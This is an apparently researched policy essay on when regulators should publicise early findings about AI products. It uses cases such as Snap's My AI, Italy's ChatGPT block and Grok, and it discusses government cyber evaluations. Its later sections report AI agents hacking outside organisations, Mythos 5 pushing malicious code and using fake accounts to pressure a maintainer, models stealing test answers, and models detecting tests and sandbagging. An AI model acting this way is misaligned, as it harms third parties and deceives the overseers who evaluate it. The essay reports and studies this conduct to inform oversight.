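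IBM must have done much of the work before the publicity began. But all three companies knew that publicity was coming, so IBM's speed supports private notice with a deadline rather than private notice alone. The other two companies missed the deadline, and no one can know whether they would have fixed their software without the news coverage.

OSHA's inspections are a better test of private notice, since the agency publicises very few of them. Violations fell by 28% to 48% after an inspection, which suggests that employers fix many faults without public pressure, although they may do so because they fear another fine. Publicity seems to reduce violations further. Johnson found that firms just above the cut-off had fewer violations at their own later inspections than firms just below it, which had paid nearly the same penalties. The sample was small, and Johnson treats this result as only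 suggestive. Snap's revised risk assessment doesn't help to show whether private notice is enough without publicity, because Snap sent it after both a formal notice and a public announcement.

### What firms may stop telling regulators

Stanciuc reports that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed that their AI agents had hacked other organisations, and that the EU's questions came later. Developers also give government testers access to their models partly by agreement. If this openness brings them bad publicity, they may disclose less and give testers less access.

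Aviation provides some evidence that disclosure can discourage reporting. In 1997, freedom of information law required Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of the incident reports it received. The number of reports halved between 1996 and 1998, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors. Accident investigators also stopped giving the authority additional information.

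In 2001, a change in Danish law required pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff to report incidents, barred the authority from disclosing their reports, and protected them from prosecution based on those reports. Over the next two years, reports about flights rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Because the duty to report, the immunity and the confidentiality were introduced together, it is hard to say how much each contributed. The fall after 1997 is better evidence about publicity, but it comes from a single small country.

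Fear of punishment can have the same effect. Prosecutors charged three Dutch air traffic controllers over a 1998 incident in which an airliner abandoned its take-off because another plane was crossing the runway. The court did not punish the controllers, but their colleagues' incident reports fell by 50%, according to Moxon. Dekker and Laursen describe similar changes elsewhere. Reports increased sharply when schemes became confidential, and fell or even stopped when legal proceedings threatened to expose the people who filed them.

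According to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, the agency has run a confidential incident reporting scheme for American aviation since 1976 and had received over 558,000 reports by about 2002. This shows that such schemes can last, but it doesn't show that a public one would have received fewer reports.

AI developers may react less strongly to publicity than pilots do, because a pilot who admits a mistake can lose a career, while a developer mainly risks fines and lost customers. Developers also can't hide every incident. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents hacked, could have disclosed the attack itself, and laws such as California's SB 53 require developers to report some incidents. Publicity would probably do the most to discourage developers from sharing information that only they have, such as reports of an internal test that nearly went wrong.

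Regulators can keep reports confidential and still learn from them and tell the public what they found. The Danish aviation authority publishes a yearly analysis without names. After many reports of aircraft straying onto runways, it ran a safety campaign and traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport. The number of these incidents in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, perhaps because more people reported them, then fell to 9 by 2006.

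### Deterrence and lost reports in the formula

Both effects change the publication threshold. Suppose that an announcement leads other developers to fix faults that would have done harm worth G, and also leads developers to withhold reports that would have prevented harm worth L. Other developers see the same announcement whether the finding is right or wrong, so G and L apply in both cases. The regulator should then publish when

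p > (C + L − G) / (B + C).

In the moderate-harm example, deterrence worth £2 million lowers the threshold from 58% to 35%, while lost reports worth £2 million raise it to 81%. Neither the value of deterrence nor the value of lost reports is easy to estimate for AI.

If G is larger than C and L together, the threshold falls below zero. The formula then implies that the regulator should name a firm it knows to be innocent, because doing so would deter enough others. Hardly anyone would accept this, which is a good reason not to count deterrence when deciding whether to name a firm early. The regulator can still deter others when it announces its final decision.

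A regulator can reduce L by treating faults that a firm reports differently from faults that the regulator finds. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, people in Denmark get immunity only if they report within 72 hours and the case does not involve an accident, sabotage or substance abuse. An AI regulator could similarly promise not to name a developer that promptly reports an incident, unless users need the name to protect themselves. Developers would then have a reason to report a fault before the regulator found it.

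## Case reports: regulators that went public early about AI products

Most of the evidence so far comes from medicines, toys, workplaces and finance, but a few regulators have also gone public early about AI products. These cases show what officials told users, what the firm changed, and how much of that depended on publicity, though we can't estimate a base rate from them.

### Snap's My AI

By October 2023, the ICO had read four versions of Snap's risk assessment for My AI. It thought they didn't properly explain how the chatbot used personal data or how Snap would protect teenagers. According to the ICO's final decision, about 35.5% of My AI's daily British users were aged 13 to 17 between 1 March and 18 April 2023, when only paying subscribers could use it.

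Snap stated in its assessments that a notice in the app told users not to share confidential or sensitive information with the chatbot. The ICO had also noticed that Snap moved this advice to a support page in May 2023 without explaining why, although there was evidence that people were sharing such information.

When the ICO announced its "worrying failure" finding on 6 October, it did not advise users on what to type into the chatbot in the meantime. Snap responded the same day, saying My AI had gone through "a robust legal and privacy review process" before release, according to PYMNTS's *Snap Faces Potential Suspension of AI Chatbot in UK*.

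Snap sent the ICO a fifth, much more detailed assessment 47 days after the announcement. In December it revised the notice people see when they first use My AI, partly to discourage them from sharing sensitive information. By mid-February it had also given parents a way to switch off the chatbot on a teenager's account. The ICO blacked out the user numbers in its published decision, so nobody outside Snap and the ICO can tell whether users left after the announcement.

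Law firms disagree about how the case ended. DAC Beachcroft writes that the ICO "actually concluded" that Snap had complied with its obligations. Pinsent Masons emphasises that Snap replaced its earlier assessments with a significantly improved one.

The decision mostly supports Pinsent Masons. The ICO dropped its finding about consultation because of the wrongly recorded risk rating, but on the quality of the assessment it found only that Snap complied as of 22 November 2023. It described the risk analysis in the first four versions as "cursory" and criticised their single-word, unexplained conclusions. The law requires an adequate assessment before a firm starts processing data, so a November assessment could not make the February launch lawful. The ICO never formally ruled on whether Snap had broken the law in the meantime, but it gave no sign that its original criticism of the assessment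 had been wrong.

The threat of having to withdraw the chatbot may have been enough to make Snap produce the fifth assessment, and Snap would have faced that threat even if the ICO had sent the notice without announcing it. Earlier private pressure had achieved less. Snap dated its fourth assessment 26 May, a week after the ICO's formal demand for documents, and sent no new one until November. But that demand did not threaten the product, so the comparison doesn't show that publicity prompted the fifth assessment.

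Users would have lost little if the ICO had stayed silent, since the announcement gave them little to act on. Adding a one-sentence warning, such as "Don't tell My AI about your health", might have protected some of them during the ten weeks before Snap revised its notice. The warning would also have damaged Snap less than talk of a worrying failure, because it contains no accusation.

If the ICO had kept quiet the previous October, other developers might have missed a warning, but it could still have warned them when it closed the case in May 2024. *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), which the ICO published at that point, quoted a senior official calling the investigation "a warning shot for industry". However, this used Snap as an example to others after the ICO had decided not to penalise it, and a casual reader could easily have concluded that Snap had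 lost.

### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, went further than the ICO and blocked ChatGPT before it had decided the case. Eleven days after OpenAI suffered a data breach on 20 March 2023, the Garante announced an emergency order against ChatGPT and an investigation of OpenAI. According to Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, it objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a massive scale to train its models.

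OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after responding to the Garante's concerns. Its changes included an age check for new Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training.

Many Italians tried to get around the block. On the first working day, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose 52 points above the expected level on Google's index. Use of a harder-to-block version of Tor, another tool for hiding a user's location, rose by about 9% over the week. Users who got through still gave OpenAI the data that the Garante wanted to protect.

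### What the block cost users

The block suddenly cut off Italian users from ChatGPT while people in neighbouring countries kept it, which gave economists an unusual natural experiment. Several studies use data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare developers' work in Italy and elsewhere.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% over two working days and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper in 2024 with a larger study, which found no significant effect on overall output. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed developers for longer and found a moderate loss.

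| Study | Developers | Period | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | First two working days of the block | Down about 50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Four working days before and four after the block began | No significant change overall |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | Eight weeks before, four during and four after the block | Down 6.4% |

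The 50% figure is the least reliable, because the researchers who published it have replaced it. Their 2024 estimate ranges from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9% in the chance that a developer produced something on a given day. One clear loss was that developers became about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or a request for a change).

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few because software projects have long cycles of design, coding and testing. That is plausible, although workarounds should have made the block less harmful over time. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether VPNs or rival chatbots could have distorted their results and concluded that a large effect was unlikely. The two studies also measure output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measure whether someone was active on a given day, so a developer who worked every day but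 wrote less would not affect their result.

They disagree more sharply about beginners. In the 2024 study, less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their work. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down with faulty answers. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong, and users missed the errors 39% of the time. Bonabi and colleagues instead found that beginners gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, while experienced developers benefited more in other ways.

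Developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4% during the block, and activities such as reviewing other people's code increased by 9.6% when access returned. The short interruption may therefore have slowed learning as well as work.

The block also affected financial analysts. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms. Forecasts became less accurate, and the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares widened.

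Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an earlier working paper by the same researchers, suggests a much larger loss. Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the block. The block alone can't plausibly have destroyed that much value. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing a month's profit should lower its value by only about 0.6%. Investors may have expected a longer ban or similar bans elsewhere, or the exposed firms may have had other problems that month.

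Bonabi and colleagues' 6.4% is probably the most useful of these figures for the publication formula, though it measures the effect of losing a product rather than the effect of a warning. Suppose 10,000 developers each produce work worth £4,000 a month, and a warning persuades a tenth of them to give up a chatbot. If the loss is proportional, the whole group's output falls by 0.64%, or £256,000 a month. That is about £3.1 million a year, more than half the £5 million cost of a false accusation in the moderate-harm example. Users lose this output even when the finding is right, so, like the spillover loss described earlier, it raises the threshold.

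The figure would be lower if developers could switch easily to another model. It could be much higher if a regulator blocked a model today, because current models complete whole software projects, whereas ChatGPT in 2023 mostly answered questions and wrote short pieces of code.

### The fine and its annulment

The Garante issued its final decision on 2 November 2024, about 19 months after the emergency order. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the breach, had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, and had no proper system for checking users' ages. It also faulted OpenAI's privacy policy and its failure to run a public information campaign the Garante had ordered earlier. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign on Italian television, radio, newspapers and the internet.

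The court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 on jurisdiction alone. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) reports that the Garante argued it could still punish breaches that had ended before the Irish regulator became responsible for OpenAI in February 2024. The court held that a pending case must move to the new lead regulator whether the breaches are past or continuing. It made the two sides share the legal costs because the question was new.

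ADVANT Nctm says the ruling amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits, but also says that the alleged breaches remain open and will presumably go to the Irish regulator. The second description is more accurate, so a regulator calculating p from past cases should record this one as undecided.

The ruling doesn't show that the emergency block was unlawful either. When the Garante imposed it, no other European regulator was yet responsible for OpenAI. Even after a lead regulator takes over, EU law lets a national authority adopt provisional measures when people urgently need protection. The court found that this exception did not apply to the fine. Another regulator could therefore still try to impose an emergency block on a chatbot, but it would have to show that the need was urgent.

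If the Garante had raised its concerns privately, Italians could have kept using ChatGPT while OpenAI prepared its changes. OpenAI might also have taken longer, since it would not have been losing Italian users every day. The Garante could also have issued a warning without a block, telling people not to enter sensitive information and letting them decide whether to keep using ChatGPT. Like the block, a warning would have done nothing for people whose data OpenAI had already collected for training.

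### OpenAI and Anthropic in the EU

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had breached Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the European Commission. Its AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Constantin recounts from press reports.

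Officials said fairly little. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the AI Act's scientific advisers that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. The European Commission says the meeting covered "incidents of loss of control of models", among other subjects. News agencies were already naming the two companies, and descriptions of the case soon became more serious.

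| Date in 2026 | Source | How it described the Commission's action |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October | dpa-AFX, a German news agency | It has demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 14 October | Virkkunen, in Dublin | The AI Office has sent requests for information (no firms named) |
| 14 October | Euronews | The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic |
| October | Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site | It is opening an investigation |
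| 4 December | Bloomberg, citing unnamed people | It is preparing formal investigations |
| 4 December | A Commission spokesperson | It has "only sent requests for information" |
| 5 December | Yicai, a Chinese business news site | The two companies face a formal EU investigation |

The first report, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), was accurate, which shows that reporters can describe an early stage correctly. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was not exactly wrong, since asking a firm questions is investigating in the everyday sense. But the headline of Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* implied that the Commission had taken a formal step it was still considering in December.

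According to Stanciuc, the Bloomberg leak also showed that some insiders thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts had questioned in October whether the AI Act covers such failures, because it exempts research. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment. If the Commission had sent them preliminary findings, they would at least have had a document to answer and a right to see some of the evidence. Instead, they had to respond to an accusation from unnamed people before any case existed.

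Qualifications can also disappear as a story spreads. Bloomberg obtained the Commission's statement that it had only sent requests, and reported that a decision to open proceedings might be delayed until January. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) retold the story a day later, relying partly on Chinese state television. It still said the investigations were only planned, but it left out the Commission's statement and did not mention a response from the companies.

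A leaked case is also harder to close publicly than an announced investigation, which the regulator can say has ended. If the Commission decides not to proceed, it may have nothing to announce, because it never officially opened a case. Readers who saw the headlines in October and December would then have no reason to change their minds.

Withholding the names therefore did not protect the companies. By mid-October, the Commission could have confirmed the names, said that it had not opened proceedings and explained what it was trying to find out. This would have done the companies little further harm and might have corrected some headlines. It could also have made their staff less willing to answer candidly, though the companies had disclosed the incidents themselves.

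Neither an announcement nor silence would have helped ordinary users much, because the hacks harmed outside organisations, which users couldn't have protected by cancelling their chatbot subscriptions. People running computer systems that an AI agent might have entered needed advice on how to recognise an intrusion more than they needed news of a legal case. The Commission could have issued that advice without saying whether anyone had broken the law.

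### Grok

Sometimes the public can see the harm before a regulator says anything. In early January 2026, users of X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok was posting the results publicly. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain how it was protecting users. Ofcom announced a formal investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened its own inquiry two weeks later.

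X first restricted the image feature to paying subscribers. Within days of Ofcom's announcement, X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept its investigation open. The change can't be attributed to Ofcom alone, because the images had caused an international outcry and several governments were also pressing X.

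An early announcement is less risky in a case like this. Anyone could check that Grok was producing the images, so the technical finding was hardly in doubt and the announcement was unlikely to mislead people about the product. The open question was the legal one of whether X had done enough to assess and reduce the risk.

Most of the victims were people whose photographs someone else had given to Grok. They could not protect themselves by avoiding it, so the usual argument about warning users hardly applies. If the announcement helped them, it was by putting pressure on X. By staying silent, Ofcom would have concealed only that it was acting, which victims had good reason to want to know.

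### Rytr

The US Federal Trade Commission's case against Rytr, a small AI writing service, shows how a settled accusation can be undone for political reasons. In September 2024 the FTC announced a complaint alleging that Rytr's tool for writing customer reviews could turn a few words from a user into a detailed review full of invented facts. At the same time, it announced a proposed settlement under which Rytr would stop selling the feature.

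Rytr therefore had a chance to negotiate before the publicity, unlike OpenAI in Italy. But no judge had ruled on the FTC's theory, and two of the five commissioners voted against the case. They objected to treating a tool as illegal merely because someone might use it to deceive people. The FTC finalized the settlement that December.

A year later, after a change of government, the FTC set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not met the legal requirements for a violation and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. Under President Trump's AI policy, the agency had been required to look for such orders. Agencies rarely admit, as the FTC did, that a change of policy led to a reversal.

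The commissioners had disagreed mainly about what the law forbids, so the reversal doesn't show that the description of the tool was false. A more cautious announcement could have stated separately that the software would write a convincing review of a product its user had never tried, and that the agency believed selling the software was unlawful. The factual statement would then have remained useful to anyone who reads online reviews, whichever commissioners were in the majority.

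The publicity did little for Rytr's customers, who presumably knew what they were asking the tool to write. Shoppers were at risk, but they could not use news about one small service to tell which reviews were fake. The publicity mainly served to warn other companies, and that warning depended on a legal theory that the agency later abandoned.

### The cases nobody hears about

These cases are all public, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose a regulator writes privately to 100 AI developers about suspected faults. Eighty fix the problem, and the regulator never mentions them publicly. It publicly names the other 20, and 10 of those then fix it. Outsiders see 10 successes after publicity and none after a private letter, although the letters worked for 80% of the developers.

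The missing cases could also make secrecy look better than it is. If a regulator asked questions about a dangerous product, accepted a poor answer and closed the file, nobody outside would know that users had gone without a warning. Outsiders know that LinkedIn changed its advertising after a request for information only because the Commission had made the request public.

The public cases also differ too much to show what effect publicity had. Snap faced a possible ban, OpenAI lost access to a national market, and X was under pressure from several governments. None of the firms had a similar competitor that received the same private notice without the publicity. The Italian studies, the only ones to measure harm to users, concern a product that was no longer available, so nobody has measured how many people stop using an AI product because of a warning alone.

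Regulators could fill part of this gap without naming anyone. Each year they could publish how many developers they contacted privately, how many fixed the fault, and how long the fixes took. They could also ask developers for weekly user numbers before and after each public announcement, and publish the percentage change even if the totals had to stay secret. The ICO already had some of the necessary figures for My AI.

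## Model evaluations and suspected dangerous capabilities

Governments also publish findings about AI models without accusing anyone of breaking the law. On 23 July 2026, two public testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released a "preliminary assessment" of how well a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, could carry out cyberattacks. Its developer, Moonshot AI, had launched the model a week earlier and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. Once people had downloaded it, Moonshot could not recall it.

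### What the testers found about Kimi K3

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current version of NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In ExploitBench, the model tried to turn 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code into working attacks, and was scored on how far it got with each. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 computers, with a 32-step route that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers let Kimi K3 into the network and gave it ten attempts to reach the end.

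| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave the model full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Full code execution, the most serious outcome, lets an attacker run any program on the target. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking until then.

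These numbers produced opposite headlines. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, led with the gap between the model and its US rivals. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*, led with the model's compliance with requests for help with attacks. Both headlines are defensible, but someone who saw only one would have been reassured or alarmed depending on which it was.

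NIST acknowledges the limits of the work. The testers used few benchmarks, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had deliberately left open. The single complete attack is also weak evidence of how often the model would succeed. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time, so an identical test could easily have led to the headline "Kimi K3 fails to break into network".

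The testers switched off the US models' safeguards, which normally block many requests for help with hacking, to measure the most those models could do. They left Kimi K3's safeguards on, but these did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the comparison of ability is roughly fair. The comparison could mislead readers about risk, because the public can't normally use the unprotected US models that averaged 76%, while a criminal could use Kimi K3. Whether Kimi K3 would help a criminal more than a protected US model depends on how well the US safeguards work, which the assessment did not test.

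NIST updated the page on 12 August, after the model's release, but the page doesn't explain what changed. The main figures match those in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which describes the July version. The phrase "without pushback" seems to have been removed. The Decoder and Callahan both used it to describe how the model had helped, and Callahan presented it as a quotation. The current page says only that the safeguards allowed such help and did not prevent the attempts. NIST may have softened a claim it could no longer support, or an editor may have fixed a loosely worded sentence, and a one-line note would have let readers tell which.

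Moonshot released the model anyway. In October it announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its next open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The assessment may have contributed to that decision, but by then many people were worried about AI-assisted hacking, and American officials had been threatening to sanction Moonshot over other allegations.

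### Does every developer get the same publicity?

CAISI had already published a report on another Chinese developer that sounded much more hostile. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on the US models to obey malicious instructions planted to hijack them. When evaluators used a common trick for getting around safeguards, that DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. The report also covered price, popularity and how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

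The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, described CAISI's test of one company's models as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". He declared that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A test of one company's models can't support a conclusion about all foreign AI. CAISI's own report was far more careful. As MeriTalk points out, CAISI called the results preliminary, acknowledged that its measurements had known limitations, and said it was not claiming that any model was superior in general.

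It is reasonable to suspect the motive. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of the most advanced Chinese models, and a report that mixes hijacking risks with prices and download counts looks partly like trade promotion. MeriTalk notes that CAISI also left Grok, which had produced misinformation and hateful language, out of its comparison. But omitting one American model cannot explain a gap as wide as 94% to 8%, and a business deciding whether to let a DeepSeek agent read its email needed to know about that gap, whatever Lutnick's reasons for publicising it.

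CAISI's next DeepSeek report addresses some of the objections, though not explicitly. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, includes no remark from Lutnick. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 cost less than the nearest US equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

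The two sides still disagreed about how good the model was. It was about two months behind the best American models by DeepSeek's figures, and about eight months behind by CAISI's. CAISI's estimate is probably better because it used some benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, including two that were not public. Its weakness is that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on only some of the tasks in its cyber benchmark and estimated the overall score from those.

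It is fairer to judge CAISI's motives by whom it names. As of December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI publications included evaluations of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, but none devoted to an American model since the body took its present form in June 2025. In late 2024, its predecessor and the UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and both published the results. Even the Kimi K3 assessment names both Chinese models but, as Shen noticed, reports the best American results as an average for unnamed models.

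UK AISI names American models in its list of publications, which includes reports on the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and one on unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations. It is less clear how Britain would treat a British developer. Google DeepMind is based in London and has a research partnership with the institute, but no entry in the list names one of its models.

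Access explains some of the difference. Anyone can test an open-weight model, but a government can test a closed one at full strength only if the developer switches off its safeguards. UK AISI says the UK government has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that commit them to work with the institute. American developers have similar arrangements with CAISI. A developer that can withdraw access has some influence over what the testers publish, whereas Moonshot and DeepSeek have none. The European Commission, by contrast, can compel access under the AI Act.

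These agreements don't guarantee access to every model. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 around the start of September 2026 without submitting it to the UK institute, the first time it had done so. Anthropic said that only certain US organisations could use the new model so far, and the American government had banned exports of its predecessors for part of the summer. These restrictions are a more ordinary explanation than retaliation for the embarrassing report the institute had published on an earlier Claude model about a month before. Anthropic was also still cooperating with the institute in October.

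### Claude Mythos 5

The embarrassing report concerned Claude Mythos 5. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual amounts of data leaving its systems during a hacking exercise. Some of the AI agents the institute was testing had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

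It went public a week later. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents targeted real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The accompanying technical paper, which Willison quotes, reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the internet. The larger figure apparently includes less serious actions, but Constellation Research used it in the headline *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*.

The August report did not settle whether the model had understood that its targets were real. If it believed that everything was part of the exercise, it might have been mistaken rather than indifferent to harm. The institute said that its analysis "presents a mixed picture and is ongoing", and published a fuller answer 80 days later.

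*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute's researchers replayed the exercise in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This makes the innocent explanation, that it thought its targets were simulated, much less convincing. The researchers found similar behaviour in models from other companies.

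Given that last result, a business that responded to the August report by replacing Mythos 5 with a competitor's model may have gained less safety than it expected. In September the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

Anthropic published its own investigation on the same day as the institute's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. Using the counting method from the institute's incident report, it finds such actions in only 1 run in 79 for the other models. It also points out that the institute had deliberately left internet access on and tested the model without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models.

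The institute had released agents onto the internet, so it had a motive to emphasise the model's conduct, while Anthropic had a motive to emphasise the set-up. Publishing together let readers compare the accounts at once, instead of reading an accusation months before the defence, and showed where the two disagreed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the test. If the models detected the test, the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

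### How tests miss a dangerous ability

Testers often fail to elicit a model's full capabilities. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do, because the institute did not tune its methods to suit them. A criminal who had months to work with a single model would have good reason to do that tuning.

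The amount of text a model is allowed to process also affects its results. Each attempt at The Last Ones ended after 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in the institute's earlier tests, results were still improving when models reached this limit. Kimi K3 had the same limit, so its average of 17 steps may partly reflect how much it writes before it acts. A finding that a model can't do something should therefore include the token limit used in the test.

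A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In an experiment from April 2026, UK AISI placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model with this information could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute has tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging, but a tester can't be sure that any method works on a model that is better at hiding its abilities than the models used to develop the method.

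A grader can mark even a model's best answer wrong if the answer key contains a mistake. This will probably happen more often as models overtake the people who write the answer keys. It is less of a problem in hacking tests, since a program can usually check whether the model obtained a protected file. Tests of advice on biology or chemistry depend more on expert judgement.

### How tests exaggerate an ability

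A model that has seen a benchmark's questions during training can score well without being able to solve new problems. This could explain why DeepSeek V4 did much better on the benchmarks its developer reported than on some of the private ones, but the developer could equally have chosen flattering benchmarks. ExploitBench has a similar weakness because it is public and uses real flaws, some of which a recent model may have read about.

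Models also cheat on evaluations. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) recounts that models in OpenAI's own testing broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Their score would have been worthless as a measure of the skill being tested, but the theft was good evidence of a different and more worrying skill.

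A test can also make an attack easier than it would be in practice. Kimi K3 started inside a network that nobody was defending. NIST appropriately concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The result doesn't show how much danger the model poses to a hospital with a competent security team.

### How much one alarming result should count

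Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the rest. For 1,000 models, the numbers work out like this:

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Chance that a model in this group is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Flagged by one test | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Flagged by two independent tests | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Cleared by one test | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |

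Harmless models outnumber dangerous ones 19 to 1 before testing, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. A flagged model is about six times as likely to be dangerous as an untested one, but two out of three flagged models are still harmless. Requiring a second, independent flag removes most of these false alarms.

Independence is hard to achieve. If half of the false alarms come from a flaw that both tests share, such as leaked questions, the second test will repeat those alarms, and a second flag will raise the probability only to 44%. Two institutes that jointly report one set of tests, as with Kimi K3, have produced only one flag. A second would need to come from a separate team with its own tasks and prompting methods. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model that CAISI had also assessed, and found that the model's ability to develop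 attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The two institutes' findings support each other to the extent that their tasks and methods differed.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of models are dangerous. If 30% were, a model flagged once would have a 79% chance of being dangerous. At least five models had completed The Last Ones by August 2026, so 5% may already be too low for hacking by the most advanced models, though it could still suit rarer dangers. Sandbagging makes the test less reliable. If 5% of models are dangerous and they evade the test half of the time, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous falls to 21%, and the chance that a cleared model is dangerous rises from 0.6% to 2.8%.

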